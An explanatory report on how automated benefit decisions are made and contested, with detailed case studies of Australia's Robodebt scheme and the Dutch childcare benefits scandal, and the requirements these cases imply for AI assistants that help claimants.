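# Designing AI assistants that help people contest automated government decisions

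## Automated decisions and the ways to challenge them

Public agencies in many countries use software to calculate benefits, check claims against other records and select people for investigation. An automated decision is an official decision that software makes, or that an official makes by relying mainly on the software's output. Such a decision can suddenly stop a family's income, or create a debt that the claimant (the person who applies for, receives or has to repay the benefit) didn't know about. Claimants can usually contest the decision, first with the agency that made it and then before an independent body.

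An AI assistant for claimants, nowadays built on a large language model, helps a person contest a decision, from reading the first letter to preparing for a hearing. People already ask general chatbots for this kind of help. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a classification in which about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government. The tasks a purpose-built assistant would need to handle depend on how the decision was made and on the procedure for contesting it.

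### Four kinds of automation

In the simplest kind of automated decision, a program uses a benefit formula to calculate an amount from income, rent and household size. The result can be open to dispute even when the arithmetic is correct, because formulas use fixed periods that may not match when people earn or pay money. Universal credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, uses monthly assessment periods. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v YN (UC)* (2026), the Upper Tribunal considered the case of a parent who reported two monthly childcare payments in the same period. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts by income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly across its fortnights regardless of when the person earned it.

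Record matching compares two databases and treats a discrepancy as a reason to act. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays child benefit, used Home Office travel data to look for parents who had moved abroad. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. In its pilot, HMRC ran the payroll check before contacting anyone, but for the wider rollout it moved the check to the end because it judged the work too complicated for the temporary staff it was now using. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned over the land border also looked like emigrants in the data.

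Risk scoring ranks people by a model's estimate of how likely they are to have committed fraud or made an error. Investigators start at the top of the list, but a high score does not prove that a person did either. The Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit in this way.

The remaining kind turns questionnaire answers into a level of support. Since November 2025, assessors who visit older Australians have entered their findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm has then set the level of funding for care at home. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the assessor cannot change that level, even when it looks clinically wrong. Officials still formally make the classification decision from what the tool has recorded, according to internal emails in the Australian Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated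 Assessment Tool* (2026). Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, EconoTimes reports in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

These differences affect how people can contest the result. Someone can correct a wrong sum with a payslip. To contest a false match, they need an innocent explanation of the record, such as a return journey by road. A needs classification may depend on one badly recorded answer. A person cannot rebut a risk score until the agency discloses what it found.

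### From the notice to the court

A challenge begins with the notice, the letter or online message in which the agency announces its decision. The deadline for a challenge usually runs from the date on the notice. In Britain, the claimant normally has one month to ask for mandatory reconsideration, an internal review in which the agency looks at the decision again. The claimant can send new information in support, and the agency can replace the whole decision.

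Since 2013 most British benefit claimants have had to go through an internal review before they can appeal. *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (IFS, 2026) describes this step as a filter that lowers the number of cases reaching the tribunals. Some people stop there because the agency has corrected its mistake, and others because they are too worn out to continue. The Department for Work and Pensions reports in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) that 28% of internal reviews over the past five years changed the award for personal independence payment (PIP), a British benefit towards the extra costs of disability. Only 34% of the completed reviews of initial decisions led to an appeal. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, the law reform charity JUSTICE proposes letting claimants appeal directly, with the department carrying out its review while the appeal is pending, so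 that nobody has to apply twice.

The next stage is a tribunal, which is independent and less formal than a court. According to Sefton Council's *How to Appeal*, a British benefits panel usually consists of a judge and a doctor, sometimes with a disability specialist, and makes a fresh decision about entitlement rather than just reviewing the department's reasoning. The panel must consider the claimant's circumstances as they stood on the date of the original decision, so a later medical report helps only if it relates to that date. The panel may also take up issues that neither side raised, so appealing one part of an award can put the rest at risk.

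Courts, and in Britain the Upper Tribunal, mostly decide questions of law. The Upper Tribunal's main task is to decide whether the tribunal below made a legal error, and it said in *KT v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* that its role does not include making primary findings of fact. *MK v SSWP (PIP)* (2025) is a typical outcome. A tribunal had upheld the end of a man's mobility award, pointing out that he drove an automatic car and had once travelled through an airport. The Upper Tribunal judge found this reasoning inadequate, noting that an airport has signs and a layout meant to guide passengers and is not comparable to a road. The judge did not restore the award but sent the case to a new panel to reconsider in full, almost three years after the original decision.

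Other countries follow a similar sequence. German claimants object to the job centre and then sue in court. Participants in Australia's disability insurance scheme ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. That order stays the same under the new method for setting budgets, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026). In the United States, the Constitution sets minimum requirements. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, courts have treated welfare benefits as a property interest, so the state must give notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker before it takes them away (Daw, Pache and Zhou, *Due Process on Hold*, 2026).

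Some harmful government actions cannot be appealed. Citizens Advice warns in *Appealing against a benefit decision* that a British claimant cannot appeal against the suspension of a benefit while officials check eligibility. The families whose child benefit HMRC suspended in 2025 therefore had no decision to take to a tribunal. They had to answer HMRC's enquiry, and could also complain.

### Who has to prove what

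The burden of proof determines which side must prove a disputed fact. It is less clear-cut in benefit cases than in lawsuits. The leading British statement comes from the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004). Lord Hope described a claim as a joint exercise in gathering facts, with "no formal burden of proof on either side". Claimants must supply the facts they can be expected to know, but the department has to ask for them because it knows which facts matter. A claimant does not lose for failing to answer a question that nobody asked.

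If a fact is still missing after both sides have done what they reasonably could, the outcome depends on which side had to establish it. The claimant has to establish the basic conditions of entitlement, and the department has to establish any exception that would defeat the claim. Mr Kerr won his claim for help with the cost of his brother's funeral. An exclusion would have applied if an equally close sibling was not receiving a qualifying benefit, but the department never asked him the questions that would have let it find out.

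By the same logic, an agency that alleges an overpayment should have to show that there was one. What else it must show depends on the benefit. In a 2026 carer's allowance case included in *Caselaw summaries* by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a man had reported his earnings but the department had failed to act on the report. The Upper Tribunal held that no failure to disclose had caused the overpayment. That argument does not prevent recovery of universal credit, because the Upper Tribunal decided in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025) that the department can recover a universal credit overpayment however it arose. An assistant that used the argument against a universal credit debt would fail on that point, however persuasive its letter. The claimant does better to ask whether the amount is right.

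Automation can also shift the burden of proof in practice without a change in the law. HMRC knew that travel data could not establish where anyone lived, but it stopped payments first and left each family to prove that it lived in the UK.

### Administrative burden

Schmitz and colleagues, following earlier work by Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, divide the administrative burden of dealing with an agency into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what the rules are and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and deadlines. Psychological costs include the strain of explaining the same case to one official after another and of not knowing what happens next.

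HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a small burden, but families whose recorded journey was to a European Economic Area country received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the exercise in roughly six months. In Missouri, applicants for food assistance had to complete an interview, in practice through a call centre so congested that callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Daw and colleagues report that nearly half of all denials there came from missed interviews and similar procedural failures. A judge ruled that the system violated due process.

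These difficulties affect some people more than others. Psychiatric disorder is the main recorded condition in 39% of ordinary PIP claims, so many people who might contest a PIP decision have to organise evidence and meet a deadline while ill in a way that makes both hard. Waiting is harder for people in poverty, since some pay for phone calls by the minute, and a household whose payment has stopped may have nothing to live on during the review. A person who reads the official language poorly can miss the one sentence in a long letter that sets the time limit. Claimants depend on the agency for next month's money, and some may pay a debt they do not owe because they are afraid of attracting more attention. JUSTICE warns that appealing incorrect decisions can itself damage people's health.

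### What a good adviser does

A human adviser takes over part of this work. Advisers range from volunteers to solicitors, and good ones first ask exactly what the agency decided, when it decided, and whether the decision can be appealed. If time is short, they file the appeal first and send the evidence later, which British procedure allows. If the deadline has passed, they explain why, since the tribunal will usually accept a late appeal for up to 13 months. In *MK*, the law centre that eventually took the case had to explain that its client had found nobody to represent him earlier.

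Once an appeal is under way, the department has to send in its response and evidence. Citizens Advice tells claimants to check that bundle for anything missing, since the tribunal will rely on it. Advisers read the bundle and compare it with what the client remembers and has kept. They also know law that the decision letter may not mention. CPAG's *Universal credit* course on work capability trains them to find the relevant regulations and case law for clients who do not fit the points test but for whom being found able to work would pose a substantial risk.

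An AI assistant that only drafts letters does a small part of a welfare rights adviser's job. Much of the rest requires judgement and candour. Sefton's welfare rights service does not usually agree to represent anyone until it has seen the appeal papers, and it may then decline and explain why. It advises people to ask for a hearing, insist on at least 14 days' notice, and describe their difficulties honestly, with examples from a bad day. An adviser may notice that a client whose health has worsened should make a new claim while the old appeal continues. A client who loses has a month to request the tribunal's reasons, without which a further appeal on the law is hardly possible.

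### How often challenges succeed

German job centres decided 476,728 objections in 2025 and revised the earlier decision in 147,213 cases (31%), according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Objections and law suits in 2025* (2026). Just under a third of concluded lawsuits also led to a new decision.

British tribunals reverse decisions more often. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that they revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the roughly 20,000 benefit appeals they cleared at a hearing in April to June 2026. The rate was 67% for PIP and 45% for universal credit. Cases took 37 weeks on average, and 129,000 were still open at the end of June. In Northern Ireland, 58.2% of appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in 2025–26, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*.

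Asked in the House of Lords how many PIP assessments tribunals overturn, the government gave a different figure, 3% (*Personal Independence Payment*, UK Parliament, 2026). Both figures are correct. The 3% is a share of all initial decisions, including awards that nobody had reason to dispute and refusals that people accepted or gave up contesting. The 67% is a share of the few cases that reached a hearing. By then the weakest cases had probably dropped out, and the department had conceded some of the strongest, changing its decision before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions. Neither figure measures how often the department is wrong or how likely a particular claimant is to win.

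A revised decision does not always mean that the agency erred. The German job centres attributed 42,303 of their 147,213 revisions to their own misapplication of the law. Almost half of all the revisions were possible only because the claimant had since sent a missing document or otherwise cooperated. In those cases officials may have decided correctly on the papers they had, although a notice that did not make clear which paper was missing would be a separate fault. Tribunals also often know more than the official did, because they can question the claimant in person, and two careful people may disagree on a matter such as how far somebody can walk. These differences affect what an assistant should look for first. In many of the German cases, it would have helped more by identifying a missing document that the claimant had than by searching the refusal for a legal mistake.

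## Robodebt: false debts and appeals that changed nothing

A missing document could hold up a payment in the German cases, but under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, a missing payslip could create a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, records that the government wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people (overview in Tasmanian Times, *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, 2023). Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, gave slightly higher totals and put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000.

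For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax records. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. Robodebt began with a pool of 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. The agency now treated the tax figure as its main evidence of income and left each person to disprove it. The expected savings depended on doing nearly all of this online, with as little staff time as possible.

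### The letter and the payslips

A claimant first received a letter about a difference between the tax office's income figure and the income they had reported. The agency asked them to confirm or update the information by a set date, and warned that it would otherwise use the tax figure, which might result in a debt. The wording ("You need to tell us") implied a legal duty to reply, but the agency had not issued the letters under any of its statutory powers to require information. Staff also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter so that people would have to respond online.

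To correct the figure, people needed payslips or bank statements from up to five years earlier, but the agency's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some claimants did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

Replying could also lead to a false debt. Some people logged on, recognised the employer and the annual total, and confirmed both. Nobody had warned them that the system would then spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year, and raise a debt based on the result.

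The system also used averaging for people who did not reply. Many had left benefits years before, and the agency wrote to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Only about 40% of people made contact in trials in 2015, so the agency had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

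The debt notice did not explain the calculation, and the agency could add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, people still on benefits then had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the agency began deducting money from their payments. The agency could also take tax refunds or savings from people who had left benefits, mostly through notices the system generated automatically. Some people feared being banned from leaving the country. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the agency raised alleged debts against them.

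### How averaging produces a false debt

This example is simplified and uses invented rates. A benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above $100. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming the benefit, then claims it for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when they have no earnings.

The tax record contains only the total of $13,000, which averaging turns into $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights.

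| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction (half of anything above $100) | $0 | $200 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $3,900 |

The student correctly received $6,500. The system calculates an entitlement of $3,900 and so finds an overpayment of $2,600, which a 10% penalty raises to $2,860.

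The student reported truthfully every fortnight, and the tax office's total is also correct. The false debt comes entirely from the dates. If the 13 working fortnights were consecutive and the employer had reported the job's exact start and end dates, averaging over that period would have put no income into the benefit fortnights, and no debt would have appeared. But employers only had to give the financial year. Averaging works for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but as Murphy pointed out, many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

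The system also sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. In January 2017, a staff member warned that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence that claimants or employers had supplied earlier.

### Why the debts were unlawful

An inaccurate estimate can be lawful if the legislation allows estimates, but Australia's Social Security Act based these benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earned little in a given fortnight would get help then. A person owed a debt only if they had received money they were not entitled to. An annual total cannot establish that by itself, because many different patterns of earnings, including the student's, can produce the same total. Joel Townsend, director of Monash Law Clinics,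 told LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, that an official cannot be satisfied about a person's income in a particular past fortnight by dividing up a yearly figure.

The agency needed separate grounds for the penalty. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) sets out the argument that the agency could impose one only if it was satisfied that the person had knowingly given misleading information or had failed in a legal duty to provide information. The agency appears to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report income, even though the debt itself was unproven.

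In 2017 an in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that officials could use averaged income as a last resort when someone had been given a chance to provide information and had not done so. The lawyer cited no legislation or case law. The argument has some merit, since people usually know when they worked and an agency cannot investigate every case indefinitely. But a person's failure to reply is not evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight, especially when the letter went to the wrong address.

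Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the agency could also have requested the missing bank statements and payslips itself or compelled others to produce them. Instead, it chose to make claimants find them, and treated their failure to do so as proof that they had been overpaid. This in effect reversed the burden of proof, although the law still required the agency to have evidence of an overpayment.

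The Federal Court's 2021 declaration covers only decisions that relied solely on averaged tax data, with no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. A letter claiming that averaging is always illegal would overstate the law and could fail if the claimant had earned a steady wage throughout the period.

### Rulings that nobody could read

Lawyers at Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and incorrectly stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. From 2016 the agency was also losing cases before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals at the time.

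Terry Carney, a law professor who had served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled on 8 March 2017 that the averaging system was unlawful. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because the agency had used averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the provisions that might have made it unlawful. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government minister Shorten gave a slightly lower count of 424 rejections and told parliament that the government's lawyers had never cited a law that permitted averaging.

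Claimants therefore won about four in five of these cases, but the 545 decisions amount to only roughly one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. Anyone who wanted to appeal first had to work out what the agency had done, which the commission considered virtually impossible from the documents people received.

When the agency lost a case, it carried out the tribunal's order in that case, obtaining better evidence where necessary, but continued averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed a ruling against averaging, although it could have gone to the tribunal's second tier. Carney told the commission that the agency usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

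An appeal would have made the cases public. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so later claimants and advisers elsewhere had no ordinary way to find arguments that had already succeeded. The rulings had little effect even inside the agency. The law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but neither department had a system for reviewing them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the agency's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

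In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a misleading report, which said the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. The two departments had misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and ministers used the report to answer critics. The government did not renew Carney's appointment in September 2017, but the commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had removed him to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 he published an article on averaging. The article and a further tribunal decision led Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm's draft of August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

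### The Amato case and the class action

Two claimants took the question to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers told the agency that averaging could not establish the debt. The agency could defend averaging and get a ruling, or use other evidence to recalculate the debt to zero and hope the case would end. It recalculated, which delayed a ruling on averaging by some months.

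Deanna Amato brought the second case with help from Victoria Legal Aid. She had received benefits as a student, and the agency had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived. She had no duty to update her address because her benefits had ended. She learned of the debt, $2,754 with the penalty, only after the agency had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. After she filed her case, the agency finally contacted her former employer and her bank, and then calculated that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

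This time the government conceded the legal point. The Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income over exactly matching periods. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from such data. Eight days later, with both sides' consent, the court declared that the information before the decision-maker could not have shown that Amato owed the debt. The government also paid her $92 in interest. There was no full hearing, but claimants could now cite a public court order.

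The class action began on the day of the November announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim for the return of the money, and ministers announced the refunds soon afterwards. The parties settled in November 2020 for another $112 million, including legal costs. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes the settlement payments, made in September 2022, as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money.

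About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from that settlement. Their debts were based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, sometimes in reply to the first letter and sometimes after receiving an averaged debt. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful scheme had tainted this evidence, but Murphy thought the argument would probably fail, so people who cooperated with the scheme could end up with valid debts.

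### Later compensation and reform

When Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he had seen little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then uncovered dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. The claimants' law firm appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

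About 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which would make the average payment about $3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Late registration closed on 15 May 2026, so an assistant that still told people to sign up would give them false hope. Recipients pay no tax on the money and need not report it as income, but those on benefits must still report changes in their savings.

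The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules that outside experts could examine. It also recommended pausing debt recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue, and restoring a six-year limit on legal proceedings to recover benefit debts. It called for the publication of first-instance tribunal decisions with significant legal conclusions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, by its own count, though some only in principle.

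A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, but changing how agencies respond to tribunal decisions has proved harder. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions after tribunal cases. In a postscript, the Ombudsman noted that Social Services was about to review debts affected by another method of dividing wages between fortnights. The department had announced that it would follow its own reading of the law rather than an August 2024 tribunal decision that cast doubt on its method, though unlike under Robodebt, both the decision and the department's position were public.

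The wider legal framework was still missing in March 2026, when the member of parliament Chaney (2026), in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, called for legislation on automated decisions. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) argues that the law now handles individual benefit grievances well but still fails to address systemic harm.

### Requirements for an assistant

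An assistant helping someone with a Robodebt letter would have needed to recalculate the benefit for each fortnight, using the dates the person worked. It would have needed to do this before the person confirmed anything, because agreeing that an annual total is correct does not mean agreeing that the money came in evenly. If the recalculation showed that the person owed part of the debt, the assistant would have had to tell them. Some people in the class action had been overpaid, and their payslips would have confirmed it.

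The assistant should also ask the agency for the legal basis of each requirement it imposes, because a demand for information, a debt and a penalty may each depend on a different provision and different evidence. Searching for earlier rulings would not have been enough in 2017, because the useful ones were unpublished. The Ombudsman's report was easy to find, and an assistant that gave official sources the most weight would probably have told people that their debts were sound. It needed to start from the Act, see that entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, and ask what evidence the agency had for the fortnights in question.

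The assistant should tell claimants who no longer have their payslips that this doesn't mean they have lost. It should help them explain why the records are missing and offer whatever else they have, such as bank statements. It should also ask the agency to use its own powers to obtain the rest. In Amato's case, the agency needed only to contact an employer and a bank to find that almost the whole debt was false.

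## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and automated fraud accusations

Between about 2012 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. Parents who could prove almost all of their costs could still owe the full amount, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, could often clear a false debt if they found the right payslips.

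A legal rule made the parents' debts ruinously large, though many accounts of the scandal blame an algorithm. The algorithm chose some of the parents for checks, but officials picked others without it.

### The risk classification model

Dutch parents buy childcare from a registered centre or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income households can receive up to 96% of the cost and high earners about a third. The tax authority pays in advance, based on the parent's estimate, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Parents have to pay the rest of the childcare cost themselves and be able to prove it with bank statements.

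Paying benefits before checking claims left the system open to abuse. In 2013 the public learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home. Politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

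That year it began using a risk classification model to decide which applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in 2020, and its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* describes how the model worked. Developers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared new applications with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring applications below that.

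One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the score, though not enough on its own to make it high. The investigators found that the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, although news reports often state that it penalised dual nationality. The investigators still judged the indicator discriminatory. Nationality can affect entitlement, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The tax authority dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

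The model estimated how likely an application was to be incorrect, not how likely the parent was to be cheating. The head of the benefits department said it was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. If an application scored high, an official checked it manually, which could delay payment and usually meant asking the parent for documents. The official could not see why the model had selected the case, so could not tell the parent what had looked wrong.

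### Parents selected by officials

An anti-fraud team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, looked for childcare businesses that organised fraud. It acted on tips from the police, health services and other tax offices. The team sometimes looked up the risk scores of a business's customers, but the tax authority told the investigators that CAF did not use the model to choose its cases.

The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, describes the team's "80/20 approach". Officials assumed that 80% of the parents involved were bad and 20% good, and treated them all alike. In the CAF 11 investigation, they unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used one childminding agency, and found no fraud.

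Officials also searched by nationality. Amnesty International reports that a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Staff looked up second nationalities in these searches, although the model did not use them. Removing the citizenship indicator from the model would therefore have left much of the discrimination in place.

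### Stopped payments and unexplained demands

After the tax authority stopped payments, parents had to prove they were entitled to them. Many asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong, but the authority consistently refused to explain. A parent might send every invoice she had and still fail because the childcare contract lacked a signature.

She had few ways to find out. Complaints went through a call centre, and from 2013 internal instructions apparently told staff not to help the parents concerned. Internal reviews could take years. Meanwhile the family had to pay the full cost of childcare or do without it, which could mean giving up work.

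Officials often also labelled parents as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence". They did this without checking whether it was true if they had marked the parent as a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. The Venice Commission cites a finding that the tax authority had judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, and that 94% of these labels were unjustified because staff had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had not told the parent the grounds. Some of the people with unjustified labels may still have done something wrong.

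The tax authority also kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, which covered far more than childcare benefit. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* states that the list had no statutory basis and that much of its data was incorrect. DutchNews (2022) reports that the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for the list, in addition to an earlier fine of €2.75 million over childcare benefit.

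### The all-or-nothing rule

If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole contribution, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove €500 of her own contribution owed all €10,000.

Suppose her childcare cost €12,500, of which the state paid €10,000 (80%) and she had to pay €2,500. If she can prove she paid €2,000 of her share, she has accounted for €12,000 of the cost. At the same 80% rate, she was entitled to €9,600, so a proportionate debt would be €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full €10,000, which is 25 times as much.

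The rule harmed poorer families most, because the state had paid more of their childcare costs and so had more to reclaim. Some parents had received about €30,000 a year, and the tax authority could reclaim payments from the previous five years.

Parliament was partly responsible. Article 26 of the 2005 benefits act made parents liable for "the entire amount of the recovery" if a recalculation left an amount to be recovered. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation and houses the highest administrative court, had warned against passing the act without a hardship clause, but parliament added only a very narrow one.

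The wording still left open how officials should calculate the amount to recover. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised the tax authority to set a lower benefit for parents who had not paid their contribution and then assess each case individually. The tax authority chose the strict reading instead.

### Why a well-argued appeal could still lose

Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State's judicial division, which overruled those courts. Dutch administrative law has a general principle of proportionality, which requires that the harm a decision does to a person not be out of proportion to its purpose. Until October 2019, the division's judges held that this principle could not apply when the tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit, whatever share of the money was in dispute.

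A parent could therefore prove nearly all her costs, explain the gap honestly and show that her family would lose its home if she had to repay, and still get no relief under the law as the court read it. The judges may not have seen everything either, because the tax authority appears to have left its general instructions out of the case files it sent to the courts. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* reports that the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained of withheld documents.

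The court had reasons for its position, since Dutch judges traditionally defer to parliament, which had decided against a general hardship clause, and a uniform rule treats similar cases alike. But in two judgments on 23 October 2019, it reversed its interpretation and applied proportionality, although the wording of Article 26 had not changed. It thereby accepted an argument that had failed for years. Its president later acknowledged that the court had put legal consistency ahead of people's circumstances.

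Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes two barriers that the Dutch parents faced at the same time, getting the evidence and having a claim that the law recognises. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms, of which 120 had ended. Among those 120, challengers with at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from liability. Stewart warns that these success rates almost certainly reflect which disputes reach litigation, so they would be a poor guide to an ordinary benefit appeal. But the platform cases resemble the Dutch cases before 2019, because more evidence would not have changed the result in either.

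### The inquiries and the compensation

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case. The tax authority's chief legal adviser wrote an internal memo the same year warning of serious problems, but parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020. That month a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, lawmakers and judges had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

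According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, a second, broader parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the cabinet and parliament had failed, public agencies had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. The inquiry criticised the Council of State for approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its consequences were known, and warned that a similar scandal could happen at any moment. It recommended wider access to legal aid, more human contact between officials and the public, and a budget of €100 million for the data protection authority. By then, social workers were known to have removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes.

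The government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. It expected several thousand victims, but more than 70,000 people applied. Staff could not review every file in a reasonable time, so the government used another algorithm to do an initial sort. The Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme* explains that fixed criteria divided applicants into those wronged, those possibly wronged and those probably not wronged, and that the last two groups were assessed manually. The entry acknowledges that some parents received money they were not entitled to, while others who were entitled waited a long time.

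In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated as victims of the scandal were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The government had accepted these parents as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had been sent one, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. Officials had warned of the problem from the start, but ministers responsible for the scheme blocked use of the records.

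The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents who reported receiving no letter. That choice is understandable after years in which officials had disbelieved parents. The records are not conclusive, since a letter may get lost or fail to explain what the parent has to prove. But an assistant that helps with a compensation claim should check the parent's recollection against the agency's correspondence log and not assume that everyone whose benefit stopped was a victim.

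### Michigan's MiDAS and Britain's child benefit checks

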